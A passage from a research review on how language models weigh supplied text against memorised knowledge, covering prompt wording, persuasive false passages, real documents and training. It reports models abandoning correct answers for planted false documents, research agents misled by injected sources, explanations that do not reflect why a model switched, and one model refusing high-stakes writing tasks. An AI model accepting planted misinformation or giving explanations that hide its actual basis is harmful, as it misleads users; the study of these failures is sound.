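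Other evidence suggests that confidence isn't always a good predictor. In DYNAMICQA, Marjanović and colleagues measured uncertainty by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating how widely the answers were spread. This measure, called semantic entropy, had no correlation (0.003) with how far the text shifted Llama-2's answers. The conflict with ClashEval may come from the different measures, or from how little the models tested in DYNAMICQA knew. Without the text, Llama-2 correctly answered only 13% of the questions about static facts and 10% of those about temporal facts, so its answers could be consistent but wrong.

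A better predictor in DYNAMICQA was whether a fact changes over time. The researchers counted each fact's edits in Wikidata and classed facts with no edits as static and those with more than one as temporal. They took disputable facts from edit disputes on controversial Wikipedia pages. They then tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on passages that contained either the original answer or a replacement. The table shows how often the models switched to the passage's answer and how often they kept a different answer of their own.

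| Model | Switched: static | Switched: temporal | Switched: disputable | Kept own: static | Kept own: temporal | Kept own: disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 6.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

All three models switched to the passage's answer less often on temporal facts than on static ones, by 17 to 19 percentage points. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that retrieval will work least well for the facts that most often need updating. But the models kept their own answer only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often on temporal facts, so most of the difference must come from other replies, such as a third answer that matched neither the passage nor the model's earlier reply. Passages about changing facts may be harder to read if, for instance, they mention several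 people who have held the same office. Passages were therefore less reliable at changing the models' answers on these facts, but memory may not be the main reason.

Among the temporal facts, text shifted Llama-2's answers less when the fact had more edits (correlation −0.27). It shifted answers about popular subjects slightly more (correlation 0.10), the opposite direction to the results on capitals. Augenstein describes changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign that a text will have little effect on a model's answer, and notes that developers had previously used popularity to guide retrieval systems. However, a regression that combined edits, popularity and semantic entropy explained only about 14% of the variation, so these measures are poor predictors of how much a text will shift the answer to a single question.

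Jeripity Venkata got the opposite result. When a regression on the five newer models included both page views and Wikidata edits, only page views predicted resistance. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the questions, arguing that PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as who directed a film. That can't be the whole explanation, because DYNAMICQA took its static and temporal questions from PopQA too.

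How the edits were counted is a more likely cause. DYNAMICQA counted changes to the fact itself, while Jeripity Venkata counted every change to the subject's entry. A politician's entry may change hundreds of times without any change to their father's name. The newer models also knew far more of the answers, so page views may have predicted resistance partly because they indicated which facts the models had learned.

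## How much do the wording and order of the prompt matter?

A few words in the prompt can have a larger effect than model size or fact frequency on how often a model gives its memorised answer. The order of the prompt also matters, but its effects vary more between models.

### Five ways to ask for a capital

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and changed only the words that followed it. They gave each of their 31 models 2,000 prompts in each of five forms:

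- Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:
- The capital of Poland is
- Poland's capital is
- I learned that the capital of Poland is
- Of course, the capital of Poland is

Their results on model size and frequency all come from the question-and-answer form. With that form, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time. The rate was 71% when the prompt simply began the sentence again, and 95% when it began with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. (Its rate with the question-and-answer form was 12% in the earlier table, which was based on written answers. Here the researchers seem to have compared the probabilities of the two capitals instead.)

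The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was at most 16.4 percentage points for GPT-2, but it reached 81.3 points for Ministral-3 Base and 91.5 for Qwen3-Base. In Pythia, it grew from 22.6 points in the smallest model to 89.8 in the largest, probably in part because small models know fewer capitals. Because the gap grows, the choice of wording affects how strongly reliance on memory appears to increase with model size.

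Fouilhé and colleagues don't know which features of the wording cause these changes. One plausible explanation is that the forms resemble different kinds of text. A statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, where the answer normally comes from the passage. A false statement followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is" looks more like a writer correcting a mistake, so "Warsaw" is the likely next word. If so, the 95% figure reflects what usually follows such a phrase more than a general tendency to disregard the prompt.

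The wording of the false statement also matters. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways and tested them on 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted only cases where the model had answered correctly without the false statement, so missing knowledge can't explain the results.

Models were more likely than average to accept a false capital when the statement was a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), cited an authority, or used formal language or baby talk ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). They were less likely to accept it when the statement was tentative ("might be"), was phrased as a question or reported someone's belief.

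Models are sometimes right to respond differently to different wording. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true even though London isn't the capital, so a model that still answers "Paris" hasn't ignored the text. The effect of baby talk is harder to justify, because it adds no evidence.

### What comes between the statement and the question

Fouilhé and colleagues also put about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question. The added text mentioned no countries or capitals, yet with it Pythia-2.8B gave the context answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. In another version, they negated the statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London." The table shows how often each Pythia model gave the false capital a higher probability than the real one.

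| Pythia model | "is London" | "is London", then prose | "is not London" | "is not London", then prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| 410M | 89% | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| 1B | 84% | 70% | 68% | 51% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 95% | 27% | 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 93% | 9% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 81% | 23% | 52% |
| 12B | 51% | 62% | 9% | 26% |

The negated statements help explain the effect of the prose. When the prompt states that the capital is not London, both the text and the model's memory rule London out, so a model that still prefers London is probably repeating the only city in the prompt. Pythia-2.8B preferred the negated city 9% of the time without the prose and 64% with it, so much of its rise from 29% to 93% may also be repetition.

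Fouilhé and colleagues note that the unrelated prose affects Pythia about as much as a coherent passage supporting the false statement. The negation results suggest that the causes may differ. They also cast doubt on whether older models always rely on a text's claim when they give the answer it contains.

The prose had the opposite effect on several newer models. It lowered the rate of context answers by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Base, but raised it by 23 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Reasoning. The content of the added text also matters. When the researchers replaced the prose with a similar length of true statements about other countries' capitals, context answers became less common in six of the seven Pythia models.

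Moving the false statement changed the results again. Pythia-2.8B gave the context answer 41% of the time when the statement came after the prose, directly before the question, and 93% of the time when the prose came between the statement and the question. This is the opposite of what would happen if models simply favoured the most recent information. When the prompt contained a long run of other capitals instead, the false statement had the least effect in the middle. Pythia-1.4B gave the context answer 7.8% of the time with the statement in the middle, compared with 29.6% when it came first.

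Repeating the false statement had a more consistent effect. When the prompt contained it twice in a row, every Pythia model preferred the false capital between 85% and 97% of the time. Four or eight copies added little.

As in the tests of model size, the models continued raw text instead of replying in a chat. The researchers chose this so that every model received the same words, but chatbot users don't usually write the start of the model's answer. The 95-point difference therefore shows how sensitive these models can be, but it is little evidence of how often users will see such a change.

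Comparing the probabilities of two capitals avoids the problem of answers being cut off at ten tokens, but it doesn't let reasoning models reason before they answer. The detailed results on position, negation and repetition also cover only Pythia, an older model family without post-training.

### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions are a more practical change to the wording because a developer can add them to any prompt. Jeripity Venkata tested their effect on 100 PopQA questions, each with a false sentence presented as a document. In one version of the prompt, the instruction was to answer "based ONLY on the following document". In the other, it was to "use your own knowledge, not the document", with a warning that the document might contain errors.

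With the first instruction, all five models followed the document in 100% of the replies that gave either answer. With the second, the rate was 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

Those percentages leave out replies that matched neither answer, which were common. The paper separately reports how often models followed the document across all 100 questions, so it is possible to work out the full results for the second instruction:

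| Told to use its own knowledge | Document's answer | Memorised answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini gave its memorised answer for 45 of the 100 questions and neither answer for 49, so its 12% doesn't mean that it gave the memorised answer the other 88% of the time. Many of the 49 replies may have been hedges or wrong guesses, since Gemini had correctly answered fewer than half of the larger set of PopQA questions without any text.

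Missing knowledge may also explain part of DeepSeek's 71%, since it followed the document on 76% of the obscure questions but only 39% of the famous ones. Still, it often used the document after being told not to, even on the famous questions, whose subjects it was more likely to know.

The instruction had an especially large effect on Gemini. In the earlier conversation test, Gemini adopted the false answer 96% of the time, even after stating its own answer. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Gemini can resist a document but follows it by default, and the comparison supports this.

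### Tasks that need the text, memory or both

An instruction to ignore the text worked less well when the text was a fuller passage. Sun and colleagues took questions with at least two documented answers and used several yes-or-no prompts to find out which answer each model treated as true. They then used the same questions and passages in tasks where the model had to copy a sentence, answer from the passage, answer from memory, or answer from both.

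The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's scores on three of these tasks. The copying scores measure word overlap, and the others measure accuracy. The last column gives the scores when the prompt included a contradicting passage and an explanation of why the passage's answer was right and the model's was wrong.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Passage plausibly contradicts memory | Contradiction with explanation |
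|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Answer from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 |
| Answer from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

The conflict made no real difference to copying, but it lowered accuracy on both tasks that required an answer. This may help explain why Kochelka and colleagues found such a small penalty for false records, since turning a record into sentences is closer to copying than to answering a question.

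The added explanation made Qwen2.5-14B rely more on the passage. That helped when the task was to answer from the passage, but almost eliminated correct answers from memory. Repeating the contradicting passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation also improved answers from the passage, and Sun and colleagues report that it harmed answers from memory less.

The models had even more trouble when they had to combine the passage with their memorised knowledge. When a plausible passage contradicted the memorised answer, the correct response was to select both answers. The five open models selected exactly those two at most 2.1% of the time.

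More forceful instructions did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared prompts that began "Try to answer based on" with prompts that began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The stronger wording raised Mistral-7B's average score across the tasks from 45.7 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had difficulty ignoring the passage when it had to answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. This seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's result that GPT-5.5 followed the document on only 5 of 100 questions when told to use its own knowledge.

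The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and warned the models that it might be wrong. Sun and colleagues used realistic passages and did not include that warning in their instruction.

Their questions also had less clear-cut answers. One was about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, which one source gives as fishing and another as a range of fields such as IT and medicine. A model that changes its answer after reading the second source has not followed the instruction to use its memory, but its new answer isn't necessarily false. The fall to 33.7% is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 has trouble ignoring a passage than that it is easy to mislead.

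### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning step by step might help a model notice a conflict between its memory and the supplied text, but recent tests don't show that it consistently shifts answers towards either one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with internal reasoning switched on and off. Each version produced about 600 responses to prompts that contained a false document.

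Internal reasoning had a small effect on how often the models adopted the document's answer, and the effect went in opposite directions for the two models. With reasoning, Claude's count fell from 284 to 262, while Gemini's rose from 286 to 298. A third of the prompts told the models to use only the document, so reasoning had little chance to change those answers. All versions also had to explain their answers step by step, so the experiment measures only the effect of extra internal reasoning.

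The written explanations revealed little about why a model had chosen one source over the other. Claude accepted a document's claim that Tsutomu Seki was a politician when the document came up in a conversation, but rejected the claim when told to use its own knowledge. In both explanations, it described Seki as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar.

Jeripity Venkata tested eight models and found 71 pairs of responses in which a model followed the document once and rejected it once. After software removed phrases such as "the document says", the explanations in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for explanations about unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's explanations clearly changed along with its answers. A developer therefore can't usually tell from an explanation whether the model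 relied on memory or the document.

Reasoning can raise accuracy without making a model less dependent on familiar material. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about Wikipedia articles, then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They compared a version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason step by step with one that was not. On questions that required reasoning, the reasoning version was 15.0 points more accurate with the real details and 12.6 points more accurate with the invented ones, so the advantage of familiar material was 2.4 points larger for the reasoning version.

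They also varied how much OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned. Its accuracy was 3.1 points higher on the real versions at low effort and about 4.4 points higher at medium and high effort. The change in this gap was not statistically significant.

A gap like this doesn't show that models were giving memorised answers. When models wrongly answered a reasoning question about invented details, their answer matched the real-world one only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. This rate may be low partly because an invented name gives a model little to recall.

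Documents that mix real and invented details are a better test of knowledge conflict. Accuracy on them fell until about half the details were invented, then partly recovered as more were replaced. This suggests that contradictions about familiar subjects themselves cause errors, but the researchers did not report how many of those errors were memorised answers.

*Understanding QA generation* (2026) found that, on edited Bangla passages, prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning brought answers closer to the model's memory than prompts with a few worked examples did. The examples may have encouraged the model to take answers from the passage, so reasoning may not be the whole cause of the difference. In the earlier tests with changed answer keys, reasoning made GPT-4o a less faithful judge but Qwen-3 a more faithful one.

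### Can a model be called stubborn?

With the question-and-answer form, the smallest Ministral-3 Instruct model gave the memorised capital 87% of the time, compared with 0% for Qwen3-14B. But the Ministral model's rate varied by 67.4 points across the five forms, so it must have been 33% or less with at least one of them. The "Of course" wording raised Qwen3-14B's rate to 95%. A test that used other forms could therefore have found that Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital more often than the Ministral model.

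Some differences between models hold up across many wordings, although Fouilhé and colleagues reasonably conclude from their results that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. Du and colleagues found that Llama 3 models accepted false claims less often than Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of similar size, averaged over 19 ways of expressing a claim. Llama-3.1-8B also scored well below the Qwen3 models on a very different test, which used passages with swapped answers. It therefore seems reasonable to say that, averaged over many prompts, Llama 3 models tend to rely more on memory than Qwen3 models.

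A result from one prompt form may not hold for others. The correlation of 0.53 between model size and memorised answers, for instance, was measured with questions that followed a false statement, and another form might give a stronger or weaker correlation. To compare models fairly, researchers would need to give them all the same range of wordings and report how much each model's answers varied. A developer choosing a model for a document system has the simpler option of testing the candidates with the exact instructions and layout the system will use.

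## What makes a supplied text persuasive, and when should a model resist it?

In the 2021 substitution tests, models often kept a memorised answer when an edited passage contradicted it. Two years later, Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models nearly always gave up a memorised answer when the contradicting passage was fluent and detailed. The use of newer models does not fully explain this difference, because the same models often ignored edited passages in Xie and colleagues' tests.

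### Passages written to convince

Xie and colleagues first asked each model a question without supplying any text and had it write a short background passage supporting its answer. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. In one passage, ChatGPT wrote that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma, a town in Mauritania, that the royal palace stood there, and that the French government's website listed it as the capital.

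Another model checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, the researchers gave each model its own background passage and asked the question again. They dropped the question if the answer changed, because the model's memory was evidently not firm. Most of the questions came from PopQA, and the rest came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. The models chose between the memorised answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

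The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA for five of the eight models, with different numbers of passages for and against the memorised answer.

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% |
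| Llama-2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% |

When all the text opposed the memorised answer, no model's ratio on PopQA was above 15.8%. Results on StrategyQA were similar except for two Vicuna models, at 32.1% and 44.9%. These low ratios partly reflect models correcting their mistakes, because the opposing passage supported the true answer when the memorised one was wrong. Without any text, ChatGPT had answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrongly.

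The ratios rose sharply once a passage supported the memorised answer, an effect Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. But with one passage on each side, the eight models scored between 43.0% and 65.4%, where 50% would mean no preference. The order of the passages could matter more than this preference. Llama-2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing one did.

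Another of their tests is better evidence that memory played a part. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% when it was given the full passage. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. The reasons in a passage therefore made ChatGPT much more likely to accept an unfamiliar answer, but had little effect when it had already memorised the answer.

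### Is coherence the reason?

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, since an edited passage can keep details that point to the old answer, like the Washington Monument in the passage about London. This is reasonable, but the new passages also contain invented reasons, such as the government website, that the edited ones lack. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of coherence from that of added argument.

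Fouilhé and colleagues extended the finding to newer models. When they replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 of their models gave the context answer more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. Given the passage, 27 of the models gave the context answer at least 90% of the time. The main exceptions were the three Ministral-3 Instruct models, at 71% to 76%.

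That result doesn't isolate coherence either. "The capital of Poland is London" is false but coherent, so the comparison is between a short text and a long one. The longer text also elaborates on the claim and may repeat it, and repetition alone had made the Pythia models answer from the context much more often. Length alone is a less likely explanation, since unrelated prose of the same length had inconsistent effects outside the Pythia family. A cleaner test would hold constant the length and the number of times the claim appears, and vary only whether the details fit together.

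Plausibility has a separate effect. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own. When a document changed a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, another Crimean city, GPT-4o accepted the change. When the document said "Simpsonsopolis" instead, GPT-4o correctly answered Simferopol, even though its memorised answer was Kharkiv. Either the invented name or the rest of the document must have helped it, so rejecting a text doesn't always mean relying on memory instead.

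*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, using only questions that all five could answer correctly without any text. The models most often resisted passages from FaithEval, a test whose false claims are obvious. They were most easily misled by passages that argued for the most tempting wrong answer to advanced psychology questions. They were also least likely to point out that these passages conflicted with the correct answer, so users are less likely to notice plausible errors.

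### When the passages disagree

Reader models trained on 100 passages rarely gave memorised answers when every passage contradicted them, but real searches can return passages that disagree. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer in half of the passages that contained it. On Natural Questions, the reader then gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%.

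Chen and colleagues conclude that when passages support different answers equally well, the reader model uses its memorised knowledge to choose between them. Part of its preference for the original answer may have other causes, because the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passages, and a random substitute answer often fits the question poorly. The preference was weaker when the substitute was more realistic.

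The reader also depended heavily on a few passages. Replacing the answer in the quarter of passages that the system scored as most relevant changed about 30% of its answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter. When the researchers negated the sentences containing the answer, for example by changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "did not win", the reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time. A model can evidently take an answer from a text that negates it, much as the Pythia models did with negated statements about capitals.

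In ClashEval, giving GPT-4o and Claude Opus four related documents alongside the altered one made them less likely to adopt its false answer, but also lowered their overall accuracy.

### Real documents

Substitution tests don't directly show how often models miss a genuine correction. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They took questions from six datasets and, when a model had answered one wrongly on its own, gave it a real document containing the right answer.

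The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On NewsQA, where the 2021 reader had given the original answer up to 75% of the time, Llama-2-7B kept its own answer 0.8% of the time. The realism of the documents is probably only part of the reason, since many of the wrong answers must have been guesses, which are easier to displace than well-learned facts.

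When the supplied text corrected a wrong answer, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer 77.0% of the time, repeated its wrong answer 1.6% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time, averaged over the six datasets. Misreading the text therefore caused far more errors than repeating a memorised answer.

The models kept their wrong answer more often when it also appeared in the document. One document stated that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model whose memorised answer was Beyoncé could find her name there and repeat it. Llama-2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the document contained it.

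To test whether the name itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues masked it in some documents and added it to others. Masking it only slightly reduced how often models kept their wrong answers. Correct answers generally became slightly less common too, so most of the affected replies seem to have changed from one wrong answer to another. Adding the name had a larger effect, even though the prompt labelled it "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, it increased how often Llama-2-7B kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5%. Adding a different wrong name would show how much of this increase comes from memory and how much from having any extra name next to the question.

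Kortukov and colleagues assumed that a search always finds a relevant document containing the answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched the web for evidence with Google and Bing, and had people label 5,490 of the resulting texts. Half of the texts took no clear position on the claim or lacked enough information to settle it, a common situation that artificial tests leave out.

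Llama-3.1-8B's verdict from memory conflicted with 58% of the texts that supported a claim, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a widely used set of artificially altered facts. Conflicts may be less common in ordinary searches, because fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute.

Hagström and colleagues also measured how far each text moved the model's probabilities for "true", "false" and "none" in the direction the text supported. In the artificial sets, contradicting text sometimes moved them the opposite way. This rarely happened with the real texts, so artificial conflicts seem to exaggerate how strongly models resist contradiction.

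No single feature of the real texts predicted their influence well. Overlap with the claim's wording mattered for the passages that Xie and colleagues had generated but hardly at all for web pages. Long refutations had less influence on Llama, although the longer of two generated passages had tended to influence ChatGPT more. Refutations from fact-checking sites were more effective, possibly because they address the claim directly and in confident language. These are correlations from two models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show whether rewriting a page would change its influence.

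The same caution applies to remedies. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven techniques for changing how much a model uses the supplied text, testing them across 11 models. Many of the techniques looked more effective on simple artificial data than on naturally occurring claims and evidence.

### Giving up a correct answer

A model that readily accepts corrections may also accept errors. In ClashEval, when the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, models adopted the document's answer in between 31.3% (Claude Opus) and 62.6% (GPT-3.5) of replies, with GPT-4o at 60.8%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that the models could answer correctly without help. When all the supplied text was false, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 56.8% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 56.3%.

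Small models may be worse at resisting misleading text. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 questions with a misleading passage in the prompt. They repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave another wrong answer 36.2% of the time, and answered correctly 4.3% of the time. The low share of correct answers may partly reflect missing knowledge, because the study selected questions that were answerable with the right passage, whether or not the models knew the answers without it.

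The current models that Luo and colleagues tested still have this problem. Even on questions the models could answer reliably, they adopted the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often.

Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, are also vulnerable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added documents supporting a false conclusion to the material available for 100 research tasks. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did on average when a single one was added. The source's apparent authority and style affected this rate, but its position in the search results hardly did. The rate was 66.2% when the misleading material was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom.

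These agents did not necessarily have memorised knowledge that contradicted the documents, since some documents described methods or results that don't exist. The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. These three models could therefore identify the false claims when that was their only task, but they often accepted the same claims while researching something else. Telling the agents to verify evidence, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

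### When should memory win?

One view is that a model should always follow the supplied text. Longpre and colleagues take this view for systems built to report what documents contain, and Kortukov and colleagues take it for documents that the operator trusts. Following the text makes updating simple, because replacing a document changes the answer, and it lets users check the answer against its source. However, the model will also repeat every error in the documents.

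Wu and colleagues argue instead that a model should judge which source is more likely to be right. They point out that a model that ignored all text would score perfectly on a test containing only false documents, so a fair test must also include cases where the document is right and memory is wrong. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) takes a similar position and describes two ways to apply it. In both, the model estimates its confidence in its memory and in the text. It then either reasons to a final answer or leaves the choice to a fixed rule.

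Whether such judgement is better than always following the text depends on how reliable the documents are. Let r be the share of conflicts in which the text is right, and assume that memory is right in the rest. In ClashEval, Claude Opus kept its answer in 58.5% of the cases where only memory was right and 4.2% of those where only the text was right. Compared with always following the text, its judgement therefore changes the share of correct answers by

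58.5% × (1 − r) − 4.2% × r

If the text is right in half of the conflicts, this is a gain of about 27 percentage points. The gain disappears when the text is right in about 93% of conflicts, or about 89% with GPT-4o's rates. Above that, occasionally trusting memory does more harm than good. A company's checked and current rulebook might be above this threshold, while results from the open web could easily be below it. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong for subjects such as drug doses.

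It also assumes that the user wants the truth. Sun and colleagues argue that the task should determine which source a model uses. For example, a summary should preserve its source's mistakes, while an answer to a health question should be correct. Jeripity Venkata found that models told to use only the document almost always do so, but many prompts contain a question and some documents with no indication of which source should take priority.

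It therefore seems best for a model to consider the task first, and to weigh its confidence and the source's reliability only when the user wants to know what is true. In either case, the model can also tell the user about the conflict. Chen and colleagues proposed that a system should decline to give a single answer when its passages disagree, but the conflict detector they trained did not generalise. After training on passages with swapped answers, it was 98.6% accurate on conflicts of that kind and 13.6% accurate on conflicts that arose from ambiguous questions.

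Luo and colleagues want models to still help, but to disclose the conflict by correcting the claim and making clear what comes from the document and what comes from the model. Only about a third of the responses in their multiple-choice tests mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user, so someone who read only the explanation could miss a conflict the model had already noted.

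Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though this doesn't prove that prompting a model to look for conflicts would make it more accurate. When the tests changed from multiple-choice questions to realistic writing tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high.

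## How does training make a model favour its memory?

Training strengthens a model's use of whichever predicts the next word better, its memory or the preceding text. The readers that relied more on memory after training on poorly retrieved passages fit this pattern. Later experiments suggest that the pattern also holds for pretraining (the initial next-word training) and instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies).

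### Three properties of pretraining text

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. They wrote every fact in several ways so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence word for word.

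The researchers ran three tests throughout training. To test memory, they asked the model about people in its training data without supplying any text. To test whether it could use supplied text, they asked about new people whose biographies were in the prompt. To test which source it favoured when the two conflicted, they asked about people in the training data but supplied biographies with altered facts.

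When each training document stated a fact only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to use text in the prompt. The researchers then put two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in random order. The models had to predict the first mention of a fact from memory, but they could predict the second by looking back at the first. Models trained on these documents learned both skills, starting with the use of text in the prompt.

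When the text contradicted a memorised fact, however, these models consistently followed the text, even though they gave the memorised facts an average probability of 0.998 when no text contradicted them. The text had never been wrong in training, so the models had no occasion to learn to favour memory over it.

Kim and colleagues therefore replaced some of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random alternatives. Changing just 1% of them made the models prefer memory by the end of training. Copying from the earlier paragraph sometimes gave the wrong answer, so memory became the better predictor once the models had learned the facts well.

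However, this gradually made the models lose the ability to use text, even about new people they had no memory of. Making some people much more common than others largely prevented this. In this version, a person's frequency was proportional to 1/r, where r is their rank, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. The models couldn't memorise the rare people as well, so they still needed the text for them. The table shows how often models correctly answered questions about new people from biographies in the prompt.

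| Facts altered in training | All people equally common | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When some people appeared more often than others in the training data and 1% of facts were altered, the models learned to follow memory for the most common people and the text for the rarest. When frequencies were uneven but no facts were altered, the models mostly followed the text, however confident they were. Balanced use of both sources therefore required repetition within documents, a few inconsistencies and uneven frequencies.

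The balance also depended on other settings. Models trained on 100,000 or 200,000 people did not develop reliable recall, nor did models trained with much more uneven frequencies. Developers therefore cannot use the 1% figure as a target for web text.

Kim and colleagues warn that removing duplicates from training data and balancing it too thoroughly could harm a model's ability to combine memory and text. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their repeated paragraphs were paraphrases, so software that removes exact copies would not delete them.

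They did find a similar sequence in Pythia, whose developers published versions saved during pretraining. Early versions tended to accept a false capital given in the prompt, while later versions increasingly gave the real capital, especially in larger models. Unlike the small models trained on people who appeared equally often in the data, Pythia remained good at using text about invented countries. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show which properties of Pythia's training data were responsible.

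### Why reliance on the text rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning makes models use supplied text more at first, but that the improvement then partly or largely disappears. This happens even though many of the tuning examples ask for a summary of a document or an answer based on one.

Researchers tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them every 50 steps. One test had 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat.

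When the researchers tuned Llama2-7B on a dataset called TULU, the share of its answers on this test that followed the context rose from 40% to almost 90%, then declined. Its accuracy on Memo Trap rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Its average score on four standard tests of maths, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising long after its reliance on the context had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the decline.

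Goyal and colleagues explain the decline with two kinds of training example. In one, the text is about Emmy's love of playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has memorised nothing about Emmy, so it needs the text to answer. In the other, the text gives the same information about Einstein. The model may already have memorised that Einstein played the violin, in which case the text is redundant.

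At the start of tuning, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's because it hasn't yet learned to rely on the text. Larger errors cause larger changes to the weights, so these examples have the most influence. They increase the model's attention to the text, meaning how strongly the words in the text affect the prediction.

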